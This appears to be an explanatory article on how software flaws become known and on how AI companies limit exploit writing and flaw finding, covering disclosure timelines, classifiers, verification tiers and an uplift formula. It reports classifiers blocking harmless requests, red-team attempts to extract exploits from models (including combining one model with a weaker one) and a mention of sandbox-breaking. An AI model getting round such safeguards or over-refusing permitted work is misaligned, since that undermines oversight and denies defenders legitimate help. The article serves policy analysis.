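# Exploits for Known Vulnerabilities and the Discovery of Unknown Ones: Where AI Assistants Should Draw the Line

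## How a software flaw goes from unknown to known to patched

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow, such as hand over another customer's files or run a stranger's commands. Nearly every large program contains some. Researchers look for flaws to get them repaired, while criminals and spies look for them to break in. Both groups now ask AI assistants to write attack code for flaws that are already public, or to find unreported flaws and then write attack code for them. Whether these two requests deserve different rules depends largely on how a flaw becomes known, who learns of it, and how long a repair takes to reach the computers that need it.

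Tidewell, an invented example, is a file-sharing server that companies run on their own machines. Anyone can read its source code.

| Date | Days since the report | Event | Who knows of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2019 | | A programmer introduces the flaw | Nobody |
| 2 February 2026 | | A researcher finds it | The finder |
| 5 February 2026 | 0 | The researcher reports it privately | Finder and vendor |
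| 30 March 2026 | 53 | The vendor fixes the public source code | Also anyone who studies the change |
| 14 April 2026 | 68 | The vendor releases the patch | Also anyone who studies the update |
| 16 April 2026 | 70 | The vendor publishes a CVE record | The public |
| 22 April 2026 | 76 | Attackers first use the flaw | The public |
| 14 May 2026 | 98 | The researcher publishes full technical details | The public, now in detail |
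| 27 May 2026 | 111 | Half of users have installed the patch | The public, in detail |
| 30 November 2026 | 298 | 95% of users have installed it | The public, in detail |

### From the mistake to the patch

In 2019 a programmer writes a function that accepts the file length an uploader states without checking it. For almost seven years nobody notices the flaw, or nobody who notices tells the vendor. During that time the flaw is a zero-day. The term can mean either a flaw unknown to those who could fix it or a flaw that somebody attacks before a fix exists, and people often confuse the two. Tidewell's flaw fits the first meaning until 5 February 2026, when the vendor opens the researcher's report. After that it would be a zero-day only if somebody attacked it before a fix existed.

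The report includes a proof of concept (PoC), code that triggers the flaw to show that it is real. Here the PoC is a malformed upload that only crashes the server. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to gain something, such as running commands or raising the attacker's privileges, and turning a crash into an exploit can take much more work. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defined tests for each in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. It counted a PoC as a success if it crashed the version with the flaw but not the repaired version. It counted an exploit only if it also read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to access. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses "PoC" more broadly, for code that would allow exploitation when someone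 runs it, which includes much of what others would call an exploit.

On 30 March an engineer puts the corrected function into Tidewell's public source code. The patch, the packaged update that customers can install, follows 15 days later. Such a wait is ordinary. Xiao and colleagues found a median wait of 19 days for the Firefox fixes they studied, and they consider Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fast.

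### From the patch to the last installation

Anyone can learn what a flaw was by comparing the software before and after the fix, a technique called patch diffing. In Tidewell's case, the comparison shows a new length check in one function, and a competent attacker can guess the flaw from that. This is possible from 30 March, though only a few people read source code changes looking for flaws. On 16 April, the CVE record makes a description of the flaw public, and the flaw becomes an n-day, a publicly disclosed flaw that some systems have not yet patched.

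The first attack comes on 22 April, six days after disclosure. The time from disclosure to the first known use in an attack is called the time to exploit, and it would have been minus six days if the attackers had struck on 10 April. Their first code works against one company's server after several failed tries. Over the following weeks, they make it reliable on every version of Tidewell and combine it with a scan of the internet for servers that run the program. Making an exploit reliable and usable against real targets at scale is called weaponization.

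Meanwhile, customers are installing the patch at very different speeds. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it, so each customer has its own gap, which began on 30 March. Half of Tidewell's users have installed the patch within 43 days of its release. The 43 days in this example is the actual median time that organizations took in 2025 to fully resolve the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, a Verizon figure that CISA officials cite in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

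Some of the stragglers have no real administrator. Others do not know that they run Tidewell, because it came inside a storage device they bought, and they must wait for the device's maker to pass on the fix. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, calls this second delay the "upstream patch gap", in which the supplier of a component has a fix but the companies that build on the component have not yet passed it on. Willis notes that for the end user, the flaw is fixed only once the update is on the device.

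### Known to whom

A flaw becomes known in several steps. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a US body that mediates between finders and vendors. Its *CVD Case State Model Introduction* describes every case by six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether users have deployed it, whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public, and whether anyone has observed attacks. Six such facts would allow 64 combinations, but only 32 can occur, because a vendor cannot have a fix ready for a flaw it has not heard of, and users cannot deploy a fix that is not ready.

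On 10 February, only the first fact holds for Tidewell. On 22 April, five hold, at least for some users, and only a public exploit is missing. CERT/CC treats an exploit as public only when others have enough detail to reproduce it, and Tidewell's attackers have not shared their code. So "a public flaw" can mean one with a single paragraph of description or one with working attack code on a popular website. An assistant that writes an exploit adds much more in the first case than in the second.

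A flaw can also be partly known. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has published the vendor, product and report date of flaws it has reported, but none of the technical details. On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* listed a flaw in Apple's macOS frameworks that the team had reported four days earlier. The public knew that the flaw existed, but as far as anyone could tell, only Google and Apple knew what it was.

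The events don't always come in Tidewell's order either. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced flaws in Maven, the main distribution system for Java software components. Maintainers often repaired a flaw silently, so the corrected version was out before the official announcement and users had no particular reason to hurry to install it. But for 106 flaws the announcement came first, and the projects that depended on the component had no corrected version to install. Secrecy made almost no difference to whether a corrected release was ready by the announcement. One was ready in 81.6% of cases where the fix was silent and 82.8% of cases where the maintainers were open about it.

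### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day custom

Tidewell's researcher followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a delay that allows for a fix. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) summarizes the usual case for coordinated disclosure. Immediate publication can set off widespread attacks before any defence is in place, but the flaw must eventually be made public because everyone it affects needs to know about it.

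The delay needs a limit, or a vendor could leave a reported flaw unpatched for years. Project Zero popularized a limit of 90 days, and much of the industry adopted it as a custom, though some organizations allow less time and others more. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default, because OpenAI expected its models to find more complex flaws that take longer to resolve.

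The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports four assumptions that the security researcher Himanshu Anand says justified the ninety-day disclosure window: the finder is probably the only one who has spotted the flaw, anyone else will take time to find it, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. Anand thinks AI has invalidated all four, and some embargoes have indeed collapsed within hours.

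Project Zero has come to a similar view. From 2021 it followed a "90+30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and, if they met that deadline, gave users 30 more to install it before the details came out. Tidewell's researcher followed this rule, so a patch on day 68 led to publication on day 98. In November 2026 the team abolished the extra 30 days. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that it will now publish after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and that this limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Anthropic will shorten its deadlines sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest, and will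 keep its seven-day limit for flaws already under attack.

In the Tidewell case, a strict 90-day limit would have made the details public on 6 May, three weeks after the patch became available. A 60-day limit would have done so on 6 April, eight days before the patch, and a 30-day limit on 7 March, more than three weeks before the vendor corrected the source code. Project Zero hopes that vendors will speed up, and Tidewell's vendor might well have done so. The vendors that the team consulted feared that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws to attackers in the meantime. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the researcher Marcus Hutchins worries that the people who maintain software will burn out and give up.

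### The CVE list and the catalogue of exploited flaws

A flaw becomes "known" largely through two public records. The first is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which gives each disclosed flaw a shared reference number. Software vendors, open-source projects and research groups can become authorities that assign these numbers. An authority may reserve a number while the flaw is still secret and fill in the record later. A published record needs only the number, a prose description and one public reference, so it may contain little that would help an attacker. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, counted 418,263 CVE records on 3 November 2026.

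The second record, CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), is far shorter, with 1,766 entries on the same day. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for a listing: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in real attacks, and there is a clear remedy, usually an update. A failed attempt counts as exploitation, even against a honeypot, which is a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a PoC do not count. Tidewell's flaw would therefore have first qualified on 22 April, however much exploit code was circulating before then.

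Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, a KEV listing is one of four factors that determine how quickly US federal civilian agencies must repair a flaw. The others are whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days when all four factors indicate high risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

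Both records are less reliable for dating events than for listing flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's incident response centre, gathered 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation from several catalogues and feeds. For about two thirds of them, the earliest date of "exploitation" was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and attacks may have begun years before. Only 15.7% had a dated patch. The researchers could not find when the vendor received or acknowledged a report for any of the flaws. What happened between 5 February and 30 March in Tidewell's case would normally leave no public trace, which is a reason for caution with any statistic about how fast vendors and attackers move.

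### Assistants' rules and the question they raise

A company that makes an AI assistant can enforce a rule about exploits in three ways. It can train the model to refuse requests such as one for a working attack on Tidewell. It can run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies and block the forbidden ones regardless of what the model would have done. And it can create access tiers, levels of permitted assistance that open once the company has verified a user or organization. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test that shows classifiers and tiers working together. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5.5 the same ten multistage attack exercises, five times each, under each of three settings. With the safeguards that ordinary users face, automated blocks stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt.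 With the settings for verified defenders, they interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. With the settings for organizations that stage authorized attacks, they blocked nothing and the model completed 34 attempts.

Where to set such controls depends on which flaws one thinks are dangerous, and two intuitions about this conflict. The first is that a public flaw adds little danger, because anyone can already read Tidewell's CVE record and its corrected code, and anyone who runs the program can install the patch. An unreported flaw has no patch, so its finder could use it against people who cannot easily defend themselves.

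The other intuition is based on the harm n-days cause. Xiao and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to them, since so many systems stay unpatched and attackers can use the patch itself to find the flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarize an older study of 11 million computers, which found that attacks on zero-days increased by a factor of up to 100,000 once the flaws became public.

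*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, according to Google's threat analysts, attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Yet the analysts recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and they suggest that n-days account for most of the growth. Zero-days also rose, from 8 a month to 11, and by subtraction they still outnumber n-days. These figures count flaws rather than victims, so a zero-day that spies use against one ministry counts the same as an n-day that criminals use against thousands of companies.

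If an assistant should refuse to find and weaponize an unreported flaw, should it also refuse to write an exploit for a published flaw that many users have not yet patched?

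## What AI companies' rules now say about exploits and flaw finding

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed rules on such requests, and their models refuse by default to write exploits, even for public flaws. Someone who asks for a working attack on Tidewell can expect a refusal both on 10 April, before the CVE record exists, and in late November, when 95% of users have installed the patch. But Anthropic lets the same person use its public model to search Tidewell's source code for unreported flaws. This is nearly the opposite of the intuition that it is safe to help with public flaws but not with unreported ones.

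### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic offers two versions of its most capable model, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Ordinary users are therefore subject to the rules for Fable.

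Anthropic set out those rules in July 2026, after US export controls had briefly taken Fable 5 off the market. It sorted requests into four categories and described what the model's classifiers should do with each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development and weaponization, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
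| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, fixing flaws already identified, questions about historical flaws | Allow |

Anthropic regards every security skill as dual use to some degree, meaning that it is useful to both defenders and attackers. It prohibits an activity if attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. The company concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as hiding from security software, but it bans them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. The high-risk activities are everyday work for penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems. In Anthropic's view, legitimate and harmful cases differ in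 who is doing the work and under what authority. An anonymous request gives no reliable evidence of either.

The high-risk list includes exploit development and makes no exception for public flaws. Anthropic's stated reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits is that attackers can sometimes build one from a published report or a patch, so the reason applies directly to public flaws. If that is right, the publication of Tidewell's CVE record on 16 April made an assistant that writes exploits useful to many more people, and so does not justify helping.

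For finding flaws, the July rule depended on uplift, which is what a model lets a person do beyond what they could do with the best available alternative. Here the alternative was other widely available models. If they could find a flaw too, Anthropic wanted Fable to find it, because the owner could then fix it and an attacker would have gained little. This situation came up in practice around that time, when Anthropic examined a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards and found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. If only Fable could find a flaw, Anthropic wanted the classifiers to stop the search.

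This kind of rule is hard to apply in advance. Before a search begins, nobody knows whether any model would find Tidewell's next flaw or only Fable would, so a classifier has to predict this from the request and the kind of code. The comparison also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java component. A model that found it in December 2021 would have given an attacker something new, but every scanner detects it today.

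In practice, users faced stricter limits than the intended rule. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through, so some harmless or nearly harmless requests were blocked. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. So in July, a company that asked Fable 5 to check its own code for ordinary mistakes had a fair chance of being refused, even though Anthropic meant to allow such requests.

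### What has changed since July

The uplift rule for finding flaws did not last long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a description of tests and safeguards dated 1 September, says that every user may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. The company still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that customers usually receive. Anthropic had already allowed source code searches with Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated 24 July, the same month as the four categories.

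Anthropic argues that people who search binaries for flaws are more often attackers without access to the source code, while people who have the source are more often defenders. It admits that some people have innocent reasons for examining a binary. For example, a hospital checking a device it has bought will rarely have the source code.

The argument is also weaker for open-source software, because anyone, including an attacker, can download Tidewell's source code. Help Net Security reported that in October Anthropic described the permission more narrowly, as covering "vulnerability finding in owned source code". But a classifier has no obvious way to determine from a folder of Tidewell's code whether the user maintains the software, runs it, or wants to break into somebody else's copy.

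This is a large concession compared with the July rule, since Anthropic mentions no exception for flaws in source code that other models would miss. One test in the September system card gave models fully patched versions of open-source programs, with no hints, and asked them to find a flaw and start to exploit it. Mythos 5.1 achieved at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. On this test, the stronger model was no better at finding flaws but much better at exploiting them. That could help explain the concession, though Anthropic does not give it as the reason.

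By November the gap in finding flaws had reopened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. In July such bugs would have been the clearest case of high-uplift finding. Yet the restrictions on Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, seem to follow the September rule. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* lists penetration testing, exploit generation and some research on binaries among the activities that Fable 5.2 blocks, but not searches of source code.

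Exploits are still banned, but the September system card shows more precisely what the ban covers. Anthropic's policy allows the model to write an input that demonstrates a flaw but forbids it to write a working exploit. For Tidewell, Fable 5.1 could produce the malformed upload that crashes the server, which is a PoC in the narrow sense, but it should not produce code that takes over the server. The security firm Gray Swan tested this boundary with 24 files that each contained a known flaw. Its automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never obtained a working exploit.

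Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers got one, but a weaker model had supplied the critical weaponization steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as much on their own. The sessions show a limit to any rule based on the stage of work, because a policy that permits fixes, explanations and demonstrations also permits material that someone can later use for another purpose.

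Anthropic's decision to pay outsiders to try to extract exploits for public flaws also suggests that it thinks such exploits can do harm. Its internal test of the same safeguards includes attacks on real CVEs, among them Log4Shell. Anthropic therefore wants its public model to refuse to exploit Log4Shell, even though it considers that finding the flaw today gives an attacker nothing new.

When Fable 5.1 blocks a cybersecurity request, most interfaces send it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model with its own safeguards. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier model. The probe and classifier together determine whether a request is blocked. Fable 5.2 works the same way. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, so the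 safeguard works partly by limiting skill to the level of an earlier model.

The safeguards also affect people with ordinary requests. TecnoAndroid reports that when a user asked Fable 5.1 to connect to a cloud server, the system classed the request as high-risk and passed it to Opus 4.8, even though Fable had set up the account. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust.

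### OpenAI's React2Shell example

OpenAI has published an unusually concrete example of its rules, using a flaw called React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182). The flaw is in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and it lets an attacker run commands on the server. React's developers announced it on 3 December 2025 and released corrected versions. Five months later, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how OpenAI would handle requests about the flaw at three levels of access.

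The opening request is for a proof of concept "with the exploit" and a document explaining it, and links to the CVE record and React's announcement. GPT-5.5 with default safeguards refuses. Either a classifier flags the conversation, or the model declines and offers defensive help, such as a scanner that checks the installed version or rules for spotting attacks in server logs. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, writes the exploit, builds a small vulnerable server to test it on, and documents the steps and the fix.

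In the follow-up request, the user asks the model to test the exploit by running a harmless command on a live target. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and instead offers to help check, without an exploit, whether the user's own systems are exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized model that OpenAI was then previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, builds a workflow for attacking the live target. However, in the only run OpenAI reports, the model attacked and compromised the vulnerable test server on the same machine.

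An identically worded request produces a refusal or an exploit depending on who has signed in. Differences in skill explain little of this, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. OpenAI describes the request's purpose as confirming that a fix works, in an environment the user has authority to test, but the request itself mentions neither the purpose nor the environment.

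OpenAI's and Anthropic's defaults agree on working exploits, even though OpenAI's default model refuses to write a "proof of concept" and Anthropic's may write one. OpenAI's example uses the term broadly, as CISA does, for code that carries out the attack. The inputs that Fable 5.1 may write only show that a flaw exists.

React2Shell also shows that publishing a flaw makes little difference to how OpenAI treats it. By May 2026 the flaw had been public for five months, with a CVE record, an official announcement and a patch, yet OpenAI chose it to illustrate a refusal. One sign suggests that OpenAI treats unreported flaws even more cautiously. It says partners may need GPT-5.5-Cyber to prepare exploits for coordinated disclosure, which normally concerns flaws that are not yet public, whereas verified users could get the React2Shell exploit without that model. But OpenAI mentions "controlled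 validation" in the same sentence, and that could involve a flaw of any age, so the difference may be accidental.

### Who can get more than the default

Both companies relax these restrictions for people and organizations they have vetted. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work to limit misuse, but defenders also need the most powerful capabilities. In October 2026 Anthropic combined its earlier programs into one with three tiers, and its *Cyber Verification Program* gives the conditions for each. OpenAI now has two tiers under the name Daybreak.

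| Tier | What it opens | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, offensive tools, exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
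| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Ranking flaws, malware analysis, incident response, confirming that patches work | Organizations, governments and adult individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses and other enterprises |

If the researcher who found Tidewell's flaw works alone, she could get Defense Access by showing a passport and perhaps taking a live photograph. That would let her confirm that a flaw is real, but it would not officially let her develop an exploit. Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access, which is only open to organizations. This boundary is awkward because exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to confirm it. In the test of Opus 5.5 described earlier, the settings for Defense Access still interrupted most of the attack exercises.

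Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A small testing firm without an established accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognized certificates, and provide evidence such as a redacted test report or a client's reference. Its staff must pass background checks and work on devices the firm controls. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. An electricity company does not qualify for it just because it runs a power grid.

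Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. If a testing firm had applied for Red Team Access on the day of Tidewell's CVE record, the target date for a decision would have fallen eight days after the first attack. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access receives it while waiting for the Red Team decision. It could therefore have started checking its clients' exposure, provided it had the separate approval that Anthropic requires for work on behalf of customers.

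Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, as well as any request with a stated malicious intent. Stated intent is a weak test because few criminals announce their plans, and claims of good intent are no more reliable. According to Anthropic's September system card, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. That is a good reason to check identity before the conversation starts, so that the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

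OpenAI's tiers differ slightly because they depend on the model as well as the user. With Daybreak Blue, a verified defender gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, and only Daybreak Red reduces them. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, needs a further approval. The React2Shell request from May seems to fit Blue, which covers patch validation, so a Blue user would probably still get the exploit from GPT-5.5. The same user should expect the default answer from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the obvious explanation is that more capable models provide more uplift, so the company wants to know more about who uses them.

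Anthropic has also tried giving people a powerful model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can prompt a model directly and steer it. Anthropic's product Claude Security therefore lets business customers point Mythos at a repository of their own code. They receive a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, but they cannot ask Mythos follow-up questions, such as how to exploit a flaw. This is an attractive compromise for finding unreported flaws, although a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to an attacker who obtains it. The product is less useful to somebody who needs to know whether a particular flaw can be exploited on a particular machine.

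The tiers also give the companies considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders may use the most advanced capabilities. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Restricted access is a particular problem for those defending against publicly known flaws, because attackers may already have a working exploit from elsewhere.

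### Known and unknown in the safety frameworks

The rules above concern individual requests. AI companies also have safety frameworks, which define the capability levels at which a whole model needs stronger protection. One might expect these frameworks to distinguish known flaws from zero-days more clearly.

Anthropic's framework has two cyber tiers. A model in the lower tier can give meaningful technical help with active cyber operations that use known attack techniques, but needs people to complete large operations. A model in the upper tier can run operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay inside a network. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, though it thought the model was getting closer to the upper one.

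A technique can be known even when the flaw it exploits is not. Tidewell's programmer forgot to check a length, one of the oldest kinds of software mistake, and attackers have known how to exploit it for decades. Their techniques would have worked on the flaw in 2025, when nobody had reported it, just as well as in May 2026. Anthropic evidently draws the same distinction. According to Help Net Security, partners had used Mythos models to uncover at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, and in September Anthropic still had "yet to see novel offensive capability". So a model can find large numbers of unreported flaws without reaching the tier that Anthropic defines by novelty.

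The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentioned zero-days explicitly. A model reached the highest level, "Critical", if it could develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The level below, "High", included a model that could automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws, whether or not anyone had published them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 mentioned neither zero-days nor known flaws. Its criterion was whether a model gave enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

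None of the three treats known flaws as a separate, safer class. OpenAI's use of "zero-day" in its top threshold seems to measure skill, since exploiting a well-defended, fully patched system is about the hardest task an attacker can face. This does not mean that n-day exploits do less damage. The thresholds also do not determine how an assistant will respond to a given request. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in its lower tier but still blocked exploit writing in the public version because the model had performed so strongly in tests.

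### Where publication makes a difference

If what matters is the stage of the work, the uplift and who is asking, then changing one of them should change the answer, and changing only whether the flaw is public should not. Tidewell allows a rough check of this against Anthropic's current rules.

If an unverified user asks about the flaw in May, after publication, Fable should explain the CVE record, help install the patch and write the corrected function. It may also write an input that crashes an old version, but it should refuse to write an exploit. Only the stage of work explains this difference, because the flaw and the user are the same. Fable may also write the exploit for a testing firm with Red Team Access, provided the firm has authority over the target.

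Suppose instead that the flaw is unreported and the user found it in the source code. Fable should still help fix it and refuse to write the exploit. The testing firm should still be able to get one, because Red Team Access covers exploit development without distinguishing published flaws from new ones. Publication makes almost no difference here, except that an unreported flaw has no CVE record to explain and no patch to install, so the easiest harmless alternatives to an exploit are missing.

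Uplift fits this pattern less well. In July, Anthropic used it to decide which searches for flaws it wanted to allow, and an unreported flaw was more likely to fail that test than a famous one. This was the main way the rules took a flaw's novelty into account. Since September, Anthropic has mostly decided which searches to allow by whether they examine source code or binaries. OpenAI appears to use uplift to decide which models a verified user can have with fewer refusals. By default, neither company uses uplift to decide whether its models can write an exploit. If they did, their public models could write one for Log4Shell, because attackers have had working code for it for years.

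Refusing every exploit is simpler in practice than judging each one. To decide whether an exploit for a public flaw adds anything, a classifier would need current information on how much exploit code is already in circulation and how many systems remain unpatched, and both change from week to week. But a blanket refusal also blocks people like the administrator who wants to confirm that a patch worked and has not gone through verification.

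All of these rules also depend on the company running the model itself. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of many of its models. Anyone who downloads them can run a copy with no classifier or identity check. When Anthropic examined the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

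## Measuring what a model adds to what attackers already have

Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models refuse to write exploits for old and new flaws alike, but the harm that an exploit would add varies enormously. An attacker who can download working code gains little from an assistant that writes it again. The baseline for measuring uplift is the tools, public code and other models that the attacker could use instead. For one attacker and one flaw, a simple formula turns uplift into harm:

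added expected harm = (chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative) × systems still exposed × harm per system

An attacker succeeds by getting a working exploit and using it on real targets within a set time. Uplift is the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it. If an attacker would succeed 80% of the time without the model and 85% of the time with it, the uplift is five percentage points, however impressive the model's answer looks. The systems still exposed are the machines that run the flawed version and that an attacker can reach. Harm per system is an average over all of those machines, including the ones a successful attacker never attacks.

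Both chances depend on who the attacker is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), grades hacking tasks by the experience they typically need. The easiest suit a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security. Apprentice tasks need one to three years of experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. With a good model, the data analyst might produce an exploit that would otherwise have taken years of study. An expert might have written the same exploit alone in a weekend, but can also use a half-wrong answer, which the analyst can't. So it isn't obvious in advance which of them gains more.

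### The same flaw on three dates

Suppose 10,000 exposed servers run Tidewell on the day its patch comes out, and a successful attacker does an average of $5,000 of harm per exposed server. A novice and an expert each want a working exploit within a week. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | 14 April 2026 (patch day) | 21 April 2026 | April 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers still exposed | 10,000 | 9,000 | 200 |
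| Novice's chance with the best alternative | 1% | 2% | 60% |
| Novice's chance with the model | 11% | 14% | 62% |
| Harm added by helping the novice | $5 million | $5.4 million | $20,000 |
| Expert's chance with the best alternative | 40% | 80% | 99% |
| Expert's chance with the model | 70% | 85% | 99% |
| Harm added by helping the expert | $15 million | $2.25 million | $0 |

On patch day, no exploit code is public. The expert has a fair chance of working out an exploit alone by comparing the old and new versions of Tidewell, but the model raises that chance a lot. A week later, the expert has had time to do most of the work, so the model adds much less.

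The novice's position has barely changed in that week. The CVE record describes the flaw in a paragraph, and the model can do more with that description than the novice can. Helping the novice therefore does slightly more harm than before, even though some customers have already installed the patch. Public exploit code eventually removes the novice's gain from the model's help. By April 2029, in this example, a free attack tool includes a Tidewell exploit, and only 200 forgotten servers are left to attack.

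The harm a model adds is only the part of an attack's harm that would not have happened without the model. An expert who uses the model on 21 April does an expected $38 million of damage, but would have done an expected $36 million without it, so the model adds an expected $2 million.

The results also depend heavily on the baseline, which is the hardest number to know. If the novice could have used an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with a 12% chance of success on 21 April, the added harm would fall from $5.4 million to $900,000. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, describes the choice of baseline as an open question. Comparing models on their own, without added tools, can set the baseline too low. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points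 out that less capable models have outperformed stronger ones when developers built them into systems designed to find flaws and write exploits.

### Anthropic's "capability gain"

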